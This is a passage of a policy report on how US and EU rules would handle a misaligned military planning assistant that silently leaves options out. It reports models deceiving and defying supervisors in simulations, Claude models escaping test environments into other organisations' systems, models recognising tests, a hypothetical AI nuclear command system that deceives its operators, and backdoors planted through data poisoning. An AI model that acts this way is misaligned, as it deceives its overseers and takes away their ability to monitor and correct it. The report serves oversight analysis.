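Apparently no public report describes a military planning assistant behaving like this. The evidence that models sometimes act against instructions comes from other settings. In 2025 simulations by Xu and colleagues, models deceived without being told to and defied a supervisor. Betley and colleagues made a model misaligned on unrelated subjects by fine-tuning it on flawed code. Anthropic's Claude models have got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

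Models may behave differently in real use than in simulations. The Anthropic incidents had real victims, but the outcome alone does not show whether the cause was error or misalignment. A model that mistakes a stranger's network for part of an exercise has made an error, but if it knows the difference and carries on, it is misaligned. There is fairly good evidence that models sometimes do things nobody asked for, but weaker evidence on whether they quietly leave things out, which is much harder to notice.

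Monitoring is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but this works only if that reasoning reflects what drives the answer, and a model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps leaves less to read. A headquarters that stores every plan and written explanation could therefore still miss a misaligned tendency.

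The White House discussed the subject with AI companies in August 2026, mostly in private. On 3 August it invited them to review its new framework for testing frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Two days later, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that officials and companies were working together on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", while the companies proposed ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026) says the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI and how people use it, though many details were confidential.

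The White House framework for testing AI models was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition from both left and right wanted it published, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that bigger companies got. The executive order behind the framework concerns hacking, and outsiders cannot tell whether the framework also covers a model that misleads its own user.

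### What each rule requires

A rule could require a test of the planning assistant before use, monitoring for the behaviour during use, or a report afterwards, or it could give someone the power to stop the system. The table shows which of these four things each rule would do for the colonel's assistant. In the assumed case, a large developer fine-tuned its public model and supplied it to a headquarters whose network the developer cannot see. For the EU Code, the headquarters is assumed to be European.

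| Rule | Test before use | Detection in use | Report afterwards | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Of the model, for loss of control; not of its planning | Developer keeps assessing the model, but cannot see this use | Serious incidents, if the developer hears of them | Developer can hold back a release; Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes the military use itself |
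| SB 53 (California) | Developer's framework must address catastrophic risk, including evasion of control | None on the customer's network | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control that causes death or injury | None |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Company monitors "alignment" in training (layer 1); outside assessment (layer 3) | Layer 1 extends to deployment | To board members (layer 4) | None over the customer |
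| Political Declaration (not binding) | Measure I, within defined uses | Measure I, for systems that keep learning | None for incidents | Measure J, for example by deactivation |
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests and senior review, for weapons | Weapons only | To Congress, when the Pentagon waives the review | People must be able to intervene, for weapons |
| NSPM-11 | Section 2(c) requires testing; section 5(f) orders standard methods | Section 6(f) includes monitoring in "controllability" | Section 3(c) leaves it to a later policy | "Corrective action" under section 6(f), but no duty to stop |
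| Fiscal 2026 defence act | Section 1533, for major systems by January 2028; section 6603, for intelligence agencies | Section 1512, mainly for security threats | Section 1061, for waivers of Directive 3000.09 only | None; section 1535 orders a study of human override |
| Fiscal 2027 House bill | Section 1524 orders a review of policy on planning systems | Section 1502, through analysis of incidents | Section 1502 | Section 1522 allows the Pentagon to remove certain AI platforms |
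| Fiscal 2027 Senate bill | Realistic tests, if the bill covers planning software | Monitoring data for those in control; section 1653 on human oversight | Repository of failures and unintended behaviour | Means to intervene or terminate |

The civilian rules come closest to addressing misalignment, but they mostly bind or guide the developer, who cannot see how the military uses the model. The military rules apply where the model is in use, but they address whether it performs its task or whether an enemy has compromised it.

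The power to stop using a model is the most common item in the table and probably the least useful one here. A colonel can stop using a planning assistant at any time without a special rule, but has no reason to unless a test or good monitoring reveals a problem.

The rules handle tampering much better. Section 1512 of the 2026 act orders a security policy for all the Pentagon's AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the risks it must address include counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access, each of which involves a person doing something wrong. The policy ought to help find the assistant's omission if it came from altered data, but a security team could follow the policy perfectly and still miss an omission that came from ordinary training.

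Section 1524 of the House bill for fiscal 2027 fits the assistant unusually well because it covers planning software, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), a clause-by-clause comparison of the two chambers' bills, describes the section as ordering a review of policy on autonomous weapons and on "AI-enabled targeting or planning systems". According to Basumallik and colleagues, the updated policy would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders who authorise, supervise and terminate a use of force. Those procedures would help investigators after a bad strike. In the supply case, though, investigators would correctly identify the colonel, who chose sensibly among three plans and never saw the fourth.

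### NSPM-11's definitions against the example

Of the American rules in force, NSPM-11 most clearly applies to the assistant. Section 2(c) covers all AI that national security agencies adopt and requires it to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Jack Shanahan, the founder of Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum "does emphasize the right things about testing, steerability, and controllability". Section 6 defines the four terms, and the requirement's effect depends largely on how officials interpret those definitions.

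*Steerability* is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues the objectives it has been given. Because it refers to internal behaviour, the definition usefully covers more than whether the answers look right. But it requires only the ability to shape that behaviour, so a system can meet it and still behave in ways its developer didn't intend. The developer shaped the assistant's behaviour, and the assistant still came out of training with a tendency that nobody wanted. Staff could probably correct it by adding an instruction to always consider waiting, but only if they already knew about the problem.

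The definition also does not specify whose objectives count. A model that follows anyone's instructions is very steerable, even by the staff officer who wants an attack. More steerability could therefore reduce misalignment while making misuse easier.

*Controllability* means being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to correct it when necessary. The headquarters can log every request, read every plan and switch the assistant off, so the assistant passes on an ordinary reading. But an option that the assistant never listed has no outcome to monitor. If the escorted convoy gets through with two soldiers dead, the records will include the deaths but nothing about the negotiation. On a stricter reading, monitoring the operation of a planning tool requires some way to notice what it leaves out, such as having staff plan a sample of cases without it. Officials could write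 that reading into the standard testing methods that the memorandum ordered for October 2026.

Two less fashionable terms, reliability and robustness, may cover this case better. *Reliability* means that a system performs "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so the result depends on the written requirement. The assistant is perfectly reliable if the requirement was "produce three feasible plans", but it fails if the requirement was "list every option that a competent staff would list". An ordinary tester could show that failure without any theory of misalignment. *Robustness* includes performance outside intended operating conditions, which would justify testing the assistant on unusual cases, where a learned tendency might be easier to see.

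The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from "intentional or unintentional performance degradation or data loss or spillage", including technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks. The assistant fits this definition badly, because its performance has not degraded if it has left out the same kind of option from the start, it has lost no data, and nobody has attacked it. The omission could be called a malfunction, though an engineer might fairly reply that the software is running exactly as built. The word "including" leaves some room for an official to argue that the omission is an incident.

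The public text defines the term but never uses it elsewhere. No section orders agencies to have an incident response or to report incidents, although section 3(c) says the later governance policy must include reporting requirements. The definition may matter in that policy or in the classified annex. If officials carry the definition over unchanged, a headquarters that discovered the pattern of omissions might conclude that it had nothing to report.

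### The steering committee on advanced AI

Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee by 1 April 2026 to think about more capable AI systems before they arrive. The order is in Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). Few Pentagon bodies have more authority to get a recommendation carried out. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, and its other members include the second-ranking officers of the services, four under secretaries and the chief digital and AI officer.

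The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* quotes IBM's description of AGI as a hypothetical stage at which AI matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task. The committee must also forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess what adversaries are pursuing and work out how to defend against it.

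Two of the committee's other duties apply to systems the Pentagon already has, because they cover "advanced or general purpose" AI. The committee must analyse how such AI could affect future commanders once it is part of military networks. It must also develop a strategy that includes ethical, policy and technical guardrails and assesses whether people can override the AI through technical, policy or other controls.

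The override clause is the part of the 2026 act that comes closest to addressing misalignment, but it would not help the colonel, who had no objection to any of the three plans and so no reason to override them. The act mentions preventing misuse but not a model that acts against its user's intentions. Still, "risk mitigation" is broad enough to include such a model, and a committee that took the subject seriously could recommend regularly comparing the AI's plans with independent ones.

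It is unclear whether the committee has done anything. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing that the Pentagon had set it up on time or that it had met. This is weak evidence of inaction, because the law does not require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks had asked Secretary Hegseth in a March letter for a staff briefing within 60 days.

The law requires only a meeting every three months and a report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and it provides no staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and that its busy members might hand the work to subordinates with less authority. The report must be unclassified, though it may include a classified annex, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee then continues until the end of 2027 with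 almost no set tasks. It can recommend a test for misalignment, but section 1535 gives it no power to order one or to stop a system.

### Incident reports in the next defence bill

The House defense bill for fiscal 2027 would do more about reporting than any American rule in force. Section 1502 would create a department-wide programme to report, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An earlier version was in the subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. As MeriTalk describes it, the programme would cover incidents from development and testing through to operation. An odd test result and a failure in the field could then be recorded in the same system, which might help someone connect them.

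*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, calls the proposed programme the first of its kind. It would protect people who make disclosures, though the firm found other details vague. Protection matters because an officer who reports that headquarters' preferred tool has been hiding options also reveals that superiors failed to notice.

Whether the rule covers a misaligned model then depends on what counts as an incident. If the final definition resembles the one in NSPM-11, the major may have nowhere to send the report. The Senate committee's repository is better here because it would collect unintended behaviour and near misses as well as failures. Negotiators could get a fairly good rule by combining the House's programme with the Senate's wording.

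The House and Senate were still working to reconcile their versions of the bill on 6 October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Nine days later, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only a Senate committee.

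A proposed amendment to the Senate bill contains the best description of misalignment in any of these American texts. Senators Adam Schiff and Banks submitted it on 13 July, and the Congressional Record (2026) prints it in full. One of the AI security risks it defines is that AI substantially reduces the ability of a developer, user, auditor or government agency to "oversee, evaluate, monitor, control, contain, restrict access to, disable, or terminate" it. This includes "unauthorized, deceptive, evasive, or malicious activity involving such artificial intelligence". The definition does not require a human attacker, and an army is plainly a user.

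The amendment would exempt companies from antitrust law so that they could share information about such risks, and even agree to delay a release, if they first notified the attorney general in writing. It would not require anyone to test for that risk or report it to the Pentagon. If one supplier found that a common training method taught models to leave options out, it could warn its competitors without fear of an antitrust lawsuit. That could help several military customers at once, but sharing would be voluntary. The Senate ordered the amendment to "lie on the table", which leaves it available for later consideration.

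### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand went further in October with the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, which would use the Pentagon's buying power to get information that developers do not otherwise have to share. Vincent reports that the Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue the regulations. Gillibrand had already introduced a broader bill in June, *To provide for secure and accountable use of artificial intelligence* (Gillibrand, 2026), which went to the Armed Services Committee.

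They would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. Whether the Pentagon's large 2025 contracts meet that threshold could depend on whether officials count the contract ceiling or the money spent. A small firm that builds a planning assistant on someone else's model might fall below the threshold, even if its tool influences more decisions than a large supplier's chatbot.

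| What the company must do | When |
|---|---|
| Disclose its security practices, who can reach the model's weights and training, and past incidents | As the regulations provide |
| Disclose past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behaviour | As the regulations provide |
| Certify that all this is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
| Report national security incidents, such as theft of the weights | Within 72 hours of discovery |
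| Report material vulnerabilities in the model or worrying conduct | Within seven days of discovering that the issue is material |

The 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a company discovers a theft, but the seven-day deadline starts only when it discovers that a problem is *material*. A company could notice that its model leaves out options, study the matter for three months, decide that it is material and still report on time. Some delay is reasonable, because strange outputs are common and most don't indicate a problem. But the Pentagon might want to hear sooner about a problem in a model it is using to plan operations.

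Unlike most of the rules in the table, the bill names two behaviours of the model, safeguard evasion and unprompted autonomous action, rather than the acts of a spy or hacker. The colonel's assistant evaded no safeguard and acted only when asked. For the bill to apply, its omissions would have to count as other concerning behaviour, and the regulations would decide what that phrase covers.

Those regulations might be narrow, because the bill's stated purpose is to protect the Pentagon from risks "arising from the security practices of such contractors". A tendency a model picked up in ordinary training does not obviously arise from security practices. The bill's sponsors also emphasise different risks. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks stressed insider threats and adversaries who want to steal American technology.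 If the people writing the rules share Banks's emphasis, they could write detailed requirements on access to weights and a single vague line on model behaviour.

A supplier can also report only what it knows. Its own tests might find the tendency if it appears in the public model, but only the headquarters can notice it if it comes from fine-tuning on military data or from instructions the headquarters added. The reporting duties require the company to inform the Pentagon, so they do not help when the Pentagon sees the problem first and the company is the one that could fix it. Nor do they by themselves require the Pentagon to stop using the model once it has a report.

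No company appears to have published an objection to the bill. The obvious objection is that foreign intelligence services would want a file describing who can access every major model's weights. Companies might also resist on commercial grounds. In its October letter, the Chamber of Commerce already opposed clauses that would give the Pentagon more rights over contractors' technical data by default. A more awkward problem is that a duty to report worrying behaviour gives companies a reason not to look very hard for it. Requiring particular tests would address this, but the provisions Vincent describes concern what companies disclose.

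Some lawmakers may prefer a lighter approach. Jackson (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding guidance to the House defence bill to help AI contractors guard against insider threats. The amendment states that no contractor has to adopt any of the guidance, and it doesn't require anyone to report how models behave. The Pentagon's Emil Michael puts the responsibility on developers, at least for hacking tools. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, quotes him as telling companies to be "careful and thoughtful" about their models' potential as weapons. His advice is sensible, but it addresses misuse rather than misalignment.

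The bill was newly proposed when Vincent described it on 8 October, and it does not appear to have come to a vote by early December. The annual defence act is its most likely route into law, but both chambers had settled their main texts months earlier, so negotiators would have to add it late. Adding it would be worthwhile, because if the law required a supplier to send repeated safety warnings, officials could hardly treat them as grounds for termination under NSPM-11.

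## Arguments for keeping the tracks apart and for joining them

Writers who see this gap disagree about whether to close it by joining the two tracks. Some would leave military AI to the armed forces, and others would have civilian and military bodies share tests and reports. A few writers would stop armed forces from building on commercial models or have rival states negotiate limits.

### Leaving military AI to the armed forces

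Officials have argued for separation more often than scholars have, usually during other disputes. When Anthropic asked for limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon replied that it would use the model only in legal ways, according to the Associated Press's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026).

Supporters of separate tracks argue that armed forces already answer to the law of war and a chain of command, and that a civilian regulator would complicate this arrangement and need access to secrets. Separation may also help diplomacy, because the UN General Assembly has repeatedly divided over military AI but not over civilian AI, and a single negotiation on both might produce nothing.

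A Lawfare article about the strike on the Iranian school gives this view some support, although it is very critical of the Pentagon. It blames a "deeply flawed" process for selecting targets rather than AI, and argues that the armed forces already have the tools to use AI responsibly. If so, the remedy is mostly to make the Pentagon use those tools.

The most serious objection comes from a law professor at West Point, the US Army's academy. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, argues that armed forces lack the feedback that corrects civilian technology. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, a judge notices, and when a hiring tool discriminates, applicants sue. The company bears much of the cost, so it has a reason to be careful. In war, competition rewards a force for adopting a tool before anyone fully understands it. Taxpayers pay for the failures, and civilians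 near a target may die from them. Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the results, and even insiders often can't establish who was in a targeted building.

Sullivan also explains why obeying the law of war may not be enough. Commanders judge proportionality separately for each strike. With AI tools, Israel went from identifying about 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Suppose the army attacked every target, and each strike was lawful and killed one bystander. About 50 bystanders would die in a year at the old rate, and in half a day at the new one.

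Defenders of separation can reply that oversight conducted in secret still counts. Military investigators can examine a strike, and congressional committees can demand classified briefings. Armies also find out when their equipment fails, because their own troops die. This last point is strong for a gun that jams but weak for a planning tool that leaves out options, because nobody sees that failure.

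Oversight also depends on someone wanting the information. Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that Congress lacked the detail to know whether a person always approves strikes, and added, "I’m not looking for detail like that."

The rules themselves may be inadequate. A March opinion piece in DefenseScoop (2026) describes a "policy vacuum" in which general Pentagon guidance takes the place of limits set by Congress. Tsotniashvili, a critic quoted by Oyer and O'Shaughnessy (2026), welcomes the Senate's attempt to put that guidance into law but warns that, without ways to hold people accountable, it may preserve only "the appearance of human control".

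The case for keeping military and civilian governance separate is good when it concerns who should order a strike, but it has much less bearing on who should check the model beforehand. A civilian institute could give an army its test results even if AI safety summits kept weapons off their agendas.

### Sharing tests and reports

Kane and Chaudhry would leave decisions on use to the government but have outsiders help check the models. They see several problems with letting private companies set such policy, as Anthropic tried to. But they think the Pentagon has a weak claim to be the sole judge while it can't verify what it buys.

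Kane and Chaudhry find that neither of the two Pentagon offices that might do the checking is able to do it. The Responsible AI Office began work on a clearer testing process in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout programme and an order to return to the office. Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Many of those who left were among its most experienced testers, according to War on the Rocks (2025). Kane and Chaudhry also report that, as of August 2026, the Pentagon had not set up the evaluation team that Congress ordered.

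The Pentagon therefore relies heavily on benchmarks that its suppliers provide. The most recent public figures for Maven's accuracy are from 2024, when the system correctly identified 60 percent of objects and human analysts identified 84 percent. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but no public evidence shows whether it has.

Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres, some of which already do classified evaluations. The testers would:

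- compare each model with human analysts on classified data;
- try to make the model invent facts or obey instructions hidden in its input;
- repeat these tests for every new version;
- measure how carefully operators check the model's output at the pace of a real operation.

They would speed up a different step, the security accreditation that software needs to run on a government network, which can take 12 to 18 months. A model could get provisional accreditation quickly but would still have to pass a separate test of whether it does its job.

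This plan would probably catch many errors and some tampering. It would do less about misalignment unless the centres added a test for it, but they would have the classified data to make such a test realistic.

Other supporters would set conditions on Pentagon purchases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that Congress require AI systems to meet standards for robustness, oversight and explainability before a contract is awarded. Each system would come with a standard model card, a short document listing the tests performed, representative training data, known failure modes and suitable uses. Civilian developers already publish model cards, and a military buyer could learn much from one without seeing the raw test results. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wants the Pentagon to accept more industrial and operational risk, but it counts testing, evaluation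 and oversight as barriers to modernise rather than eliminate.

Allison McManus made a similar case to Congress on 22 October 2026 in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The paper proposes using the defence bill for fiscal 2027 to make the Pentagon uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops AI-enabled capabilities. Military reviews already cover legality, so civilian methods could add most to the wider aim of safety. The defence bill is also a practical choice, since Basumallik and colleagues count it among the few bills that Congress must pass each year.

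Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, argues in *What Both Anthropic and the Pentagon Get Wrong* that strong rules from Congress would ensure that AI developers compete on equal terms. Without such rules, a developer that insists on a safety condition can lose a contract to one that doesn't.

Some of the joint work would be ordinary. In Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails*, the former Pentagon cyber official Mieke Eoyang points out that a safeguard against helping users kill people makes little sense in an army. But an army does want an alarm when a service member asks a model how to evade security and sell classified data. Developers know how to build such an alarm and could draw on the armed forces' knowledge of what should trigger it.

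Sullivan's argument also raises a problem for this proposal. Civilian methods developed where outsiders could review a product and companies faced consequences for their mistakes, so they may fail in institutions that work in secret and reward speed. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* adds that Silicon Valley also struggles to show whether AI works in the real world. Since both testing systems are inadequate, joining them would not by itself fix the problem.

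The Pentagon might also evade whatever Congress requires. Michael Klare told Responsible Statecraft that a determined department "will always find a way to get around Congress". John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict notes that national security bills often include waivers. He would rather have Congress vote to allow each AI system that could kill civilians with little human involvement than let the president waive a ban. A required vote would be much harder to evade, but this approach seems workable only for a few weapons, because Congress could not vote on every update to a planning assistant.

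Supporters have a better answer to the complaint that testing slows everything down, which is to point to other causes of delay. Scharre (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, agrees that the Pentagon should adopt AI faster but blames the delay on rigid bureaucracy, slow purchasing and a military culture that resists change. He calls it a fallacy to blame policies or ethical worries. Kane and Chaudhry's figures fit his account, since an engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance. An extra month of testing would matter less if officials shortened these other delays.

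### Building military models separately

Sharing test results is useful because soldiers and civilians use much the same models. *Mind the Gap*, an October 2024 paper by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, treats that overlap as the danger and argues that states may need to insulate military AI from commercial foundation (general-purpose) models. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise civilian testing on engineering grounds.

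The argument starts with personal data. Developers train models on material scraped from the web or bought from data brokers, and much of it concerns identifiable people. An army can use the same kind of information to find and watch people. Outsiders can recover some of the training data by querying the model, without having its weights. One attack tests whether a particular record was in the training data, and another extracts the record itself. Making a model "unlearn" a record can help an attacker reconstruct it. A hostile state could therefore use a commercial model to learn about the people whose data went into it, or to help choose targets among them.

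The paper also warns that a military buyer takes on weaknesses it can't trace. An enemy can plant false material on websites that developers will later scrape, and someone hired to rate a model's answers can deliberately reward bad ones. The resulting model might behave normally until it meets a trigger. Military and other safety-critical projects normally require traceability, a record of everything that went into a system and who worked on it. Nobody can provide that for billions of web pages and a scattered, partly unknown workforce. The paper argues that fine-tuning and added safeguards don't solve the problem, because attackers can get around them.

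Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker want states to require traceability for military AI and to keep personal data out of commercial training sets. They also want states to assess whether they can build military-only models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate and protect intelligence better.

Building a separate frontier model for the military would be very expensive. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) mentions companies considering computing clusters that cost $4 billion each. The Pentagon's four large AI contracts of 2025 had a combined ceiling of $800 million, a fifth of the cost of one cluster. The department is also short of machine-learning engineers, and Kane and Chaudhry report that its contracts often leave it without the right to train AI on data from its own operations. A military-only model would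 also not benefit from civilian testing of commercial models or from millions of public users finding faults.

Generous and colleagues, who are affiliated with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, call for closer partnerships with AI companies so that national security agencies can use frontier models. They point out that China has already tied its AI companies closely to its army. A force limited to its own weaker model might face an enemy with a better one. But they also warn that a rogue AI could deceive its overseers, copy itself and be impossible to deter, and they call this a blind spot because defence planning assumes human adversaries.

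*Mind the Gap* partly answers this by arguing that a narrow model built for one military task can do it better than a general one. This is plausible for recognising vehicles in drone footage but much less so for drafting a campaign plan, where a general-purpose model's broad knowledge is the reason to use it. The paper also concedes that a military-only model would still make mistakes, and that people who could observe its output could still extract training data.

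If the military used separate models, complete training records could help investigators trace a misaligned tendency to its source, but far fewer people would be looking for one. Using separate models only for a few targeting systems, where traceability matters most, seems easier to justify than replacing every commercial model on a military network.

### Negotiating limits with rivals

In a June 2026 position paper addressed to AI researchers, Fujimoto and Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory call for diplomatic agreements to limit military AI that threatens public safety, deterrence or the balance of power. They argue that AI researchers must take a leading role because diplomats have no technical means of checking whether a state is complying.

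Fujimoto and Benz take nuclear arms control as their model. The United States began with a large nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union. As the gap closed, both sides built forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate, so neither could expect to win a nuclear war. But each kept looking for an edge, for instance by putting more warheads on each missile or building better defences, which made the balance unstable. The two governments then negotiated limits on some of the weapons responsible. Fujimoto and Benz see a similar race in military AI, and a similar chance for rivals to gain from restraint.

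They also explain why AI would be harder to control. A missile treaty assumes that a government controls its missiles. If an AI model deceived its commanders, a state could break a treaty its leaders meant to keep. In one of their hypothetical cases, an AI nuclear command system shows its operators perfect security logs and an ally's confirmations, but it discounts those confirmations and recommends a pre-emptive strike while appearing to advise restraint. Misalignment is therefore central to their argument, while few official military texts treat it as central.

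Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to define dangerous capabilities precisely and to find ways for several states to inspect weights, code, training data and logs without revealing secrets. They also suggest tamper-resistant monitoring of the computing power that states use for military AI, if research confirms that more computing power means more risk.

They also suggest that each side should insist that its *adversary* keep humans in control. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, disregarded procedure and called it a false alarm. He was right, because the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The United States was safer with Petrov at that post than with a machine that followed the procedure.

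The paper acknowledges that the nuclear analogy has limits. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical facilities, but software is easier to produce and spread. AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate. The claim that AI depends less on physical facilities is hard to reconcile with the idea of limiting computing power, which works only if dangerous systems need a lot of hardware. A cap on military computing could also miss the usual arrangement today, in which a company trains a model for the public and an army buys a copy.

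Fujimoto and Benz themselves raise the hardest objection, which is that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification system, because private companies do much of the research, many people can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. The same is true of AI, and software is even harder to inspect than a laboratory. Critics also fear that openness would show an enemy where to attack. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof sees little room for international coordination, according to Brookings, and Sullivan writes that even modest efforts at international legal limits appear "dead on arrival".

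They reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, which is true but doesn't make verification easier. A better answer is confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation and need no agreed limits. Two rivals could, for example, tell each other how they test AI in their warning systems. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 on human control of nuclear decisions without inspections. Researchers can also work on verification now, so that a method exists if governments ever want one.

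### Facts that could settle parts of the dispute

All four views depend partly on whether evaluators can share test results without exposing weaknesses, which probably varies with the result. A warning that a model tends to leave civilian buildings out of long reports helps its users far more than it helps an enemy. But an enemy could directly use an exact pattern that makes a model overlook a tank, so only the developer and cleared testers should see it.

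Secrecy also protects less when the public and military versions have the same fault, because an enemy can find it in the public one. *Mind the Gap* claims that attackers can always devise attacks that work across all existing foundation models. The Pentagon could test this claim on its own systems by having a team attack a public model and counting how many of the successful attacks also work on the defence version. If most do, keeping the results secret mainly harms the people who need the warning.

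| Question | What depends on the answer | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Do military reviewers catch a model's bad recommendations? | Whether armed forces can safely work without outside evaluators | Have independent reviewers recheck a random sample of past recommendations |
| How much delay does testing cause? | Whether shared testing would keep useful tools from troops | Time each step from a model's public release to its first military use |
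| Can a traceable, military-only model match a commercial one? | Whether insulation is worth its cost | Give both the same military tasks and the same attacks |
| Can inspectors confirm a limit on a model without learning secrets? | Whether states could verify an arms-control agreement | Try it between allies, with one side secretly breaking the limit |

Armed forces hold most of the evidence on the first two questions, and much of it is secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell how well the present separation works. A government that wanted to defend the separation could start by letting independent reviewers with security clearances see the records.
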